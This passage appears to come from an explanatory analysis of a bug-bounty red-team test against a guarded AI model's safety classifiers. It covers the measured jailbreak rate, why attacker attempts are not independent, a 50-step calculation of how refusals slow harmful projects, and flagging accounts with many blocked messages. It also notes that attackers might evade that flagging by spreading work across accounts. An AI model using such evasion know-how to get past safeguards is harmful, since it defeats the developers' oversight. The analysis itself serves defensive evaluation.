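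One weakness in 198,000 attempts is a rate of about 0.005 per thousand. If the attempts were independent draws from the attacks that the system will face, which is a generous assumption, the 95 percent upper bound would be about 0.024 per thousand, nearly five times the measured rate. A million attempts would turn up about 5 weaknesses at the measured rate and 24 at the upper bound.

Real attackers' attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from each refusal, copy one another and use new tools. The best attackers may also have stayed away from a test that paid at most $35,000. Once someone finds a working attack, anyone who hears of it can use it, and its success rate stays high until the developers fix the problem. The test's success rate therefore reflects how hard it was for those testers to find a weakness and doesn't predict how often attacks will succeed next year.

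Sharma and colleagues illustrate how much that difficulty matters with a process of 50 steps, all of which must succeed. They assume that an amateur with an unguarded model has a 0.95 chance of success at each step. For the guarded prototype, they use the results of their best attacker, who got detailed help in 60 percent of cases and partial help, with a success rate of 0.5, in the other 40 percent. The average is 0.77 per step. Over 50 steps, this lowers the chance of finishing by a factor of (0.95/0.77)⁵⁰, or about 36,000, though the paper reports around 100,000. The calculation assumes that steps are independent and that failed steps can't be repeated, so the true factor may be far smaller. But even a modest loss of reliability at each step makes a long project much harder.

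Slow attacks also give the defender time to respond. Testers of the final system made about 114 attempts per hour, or roughly 3,400 in 30 hours. Cunningham and colleagues counted only testers who had more than 5 percent of their messages refused, so a tester who needed 30 hours would have had at least 170 refusals before the first success. A company that flags accounts with many blocked messages could intervene long before then, unless the attacker spreads the work over many accounts.
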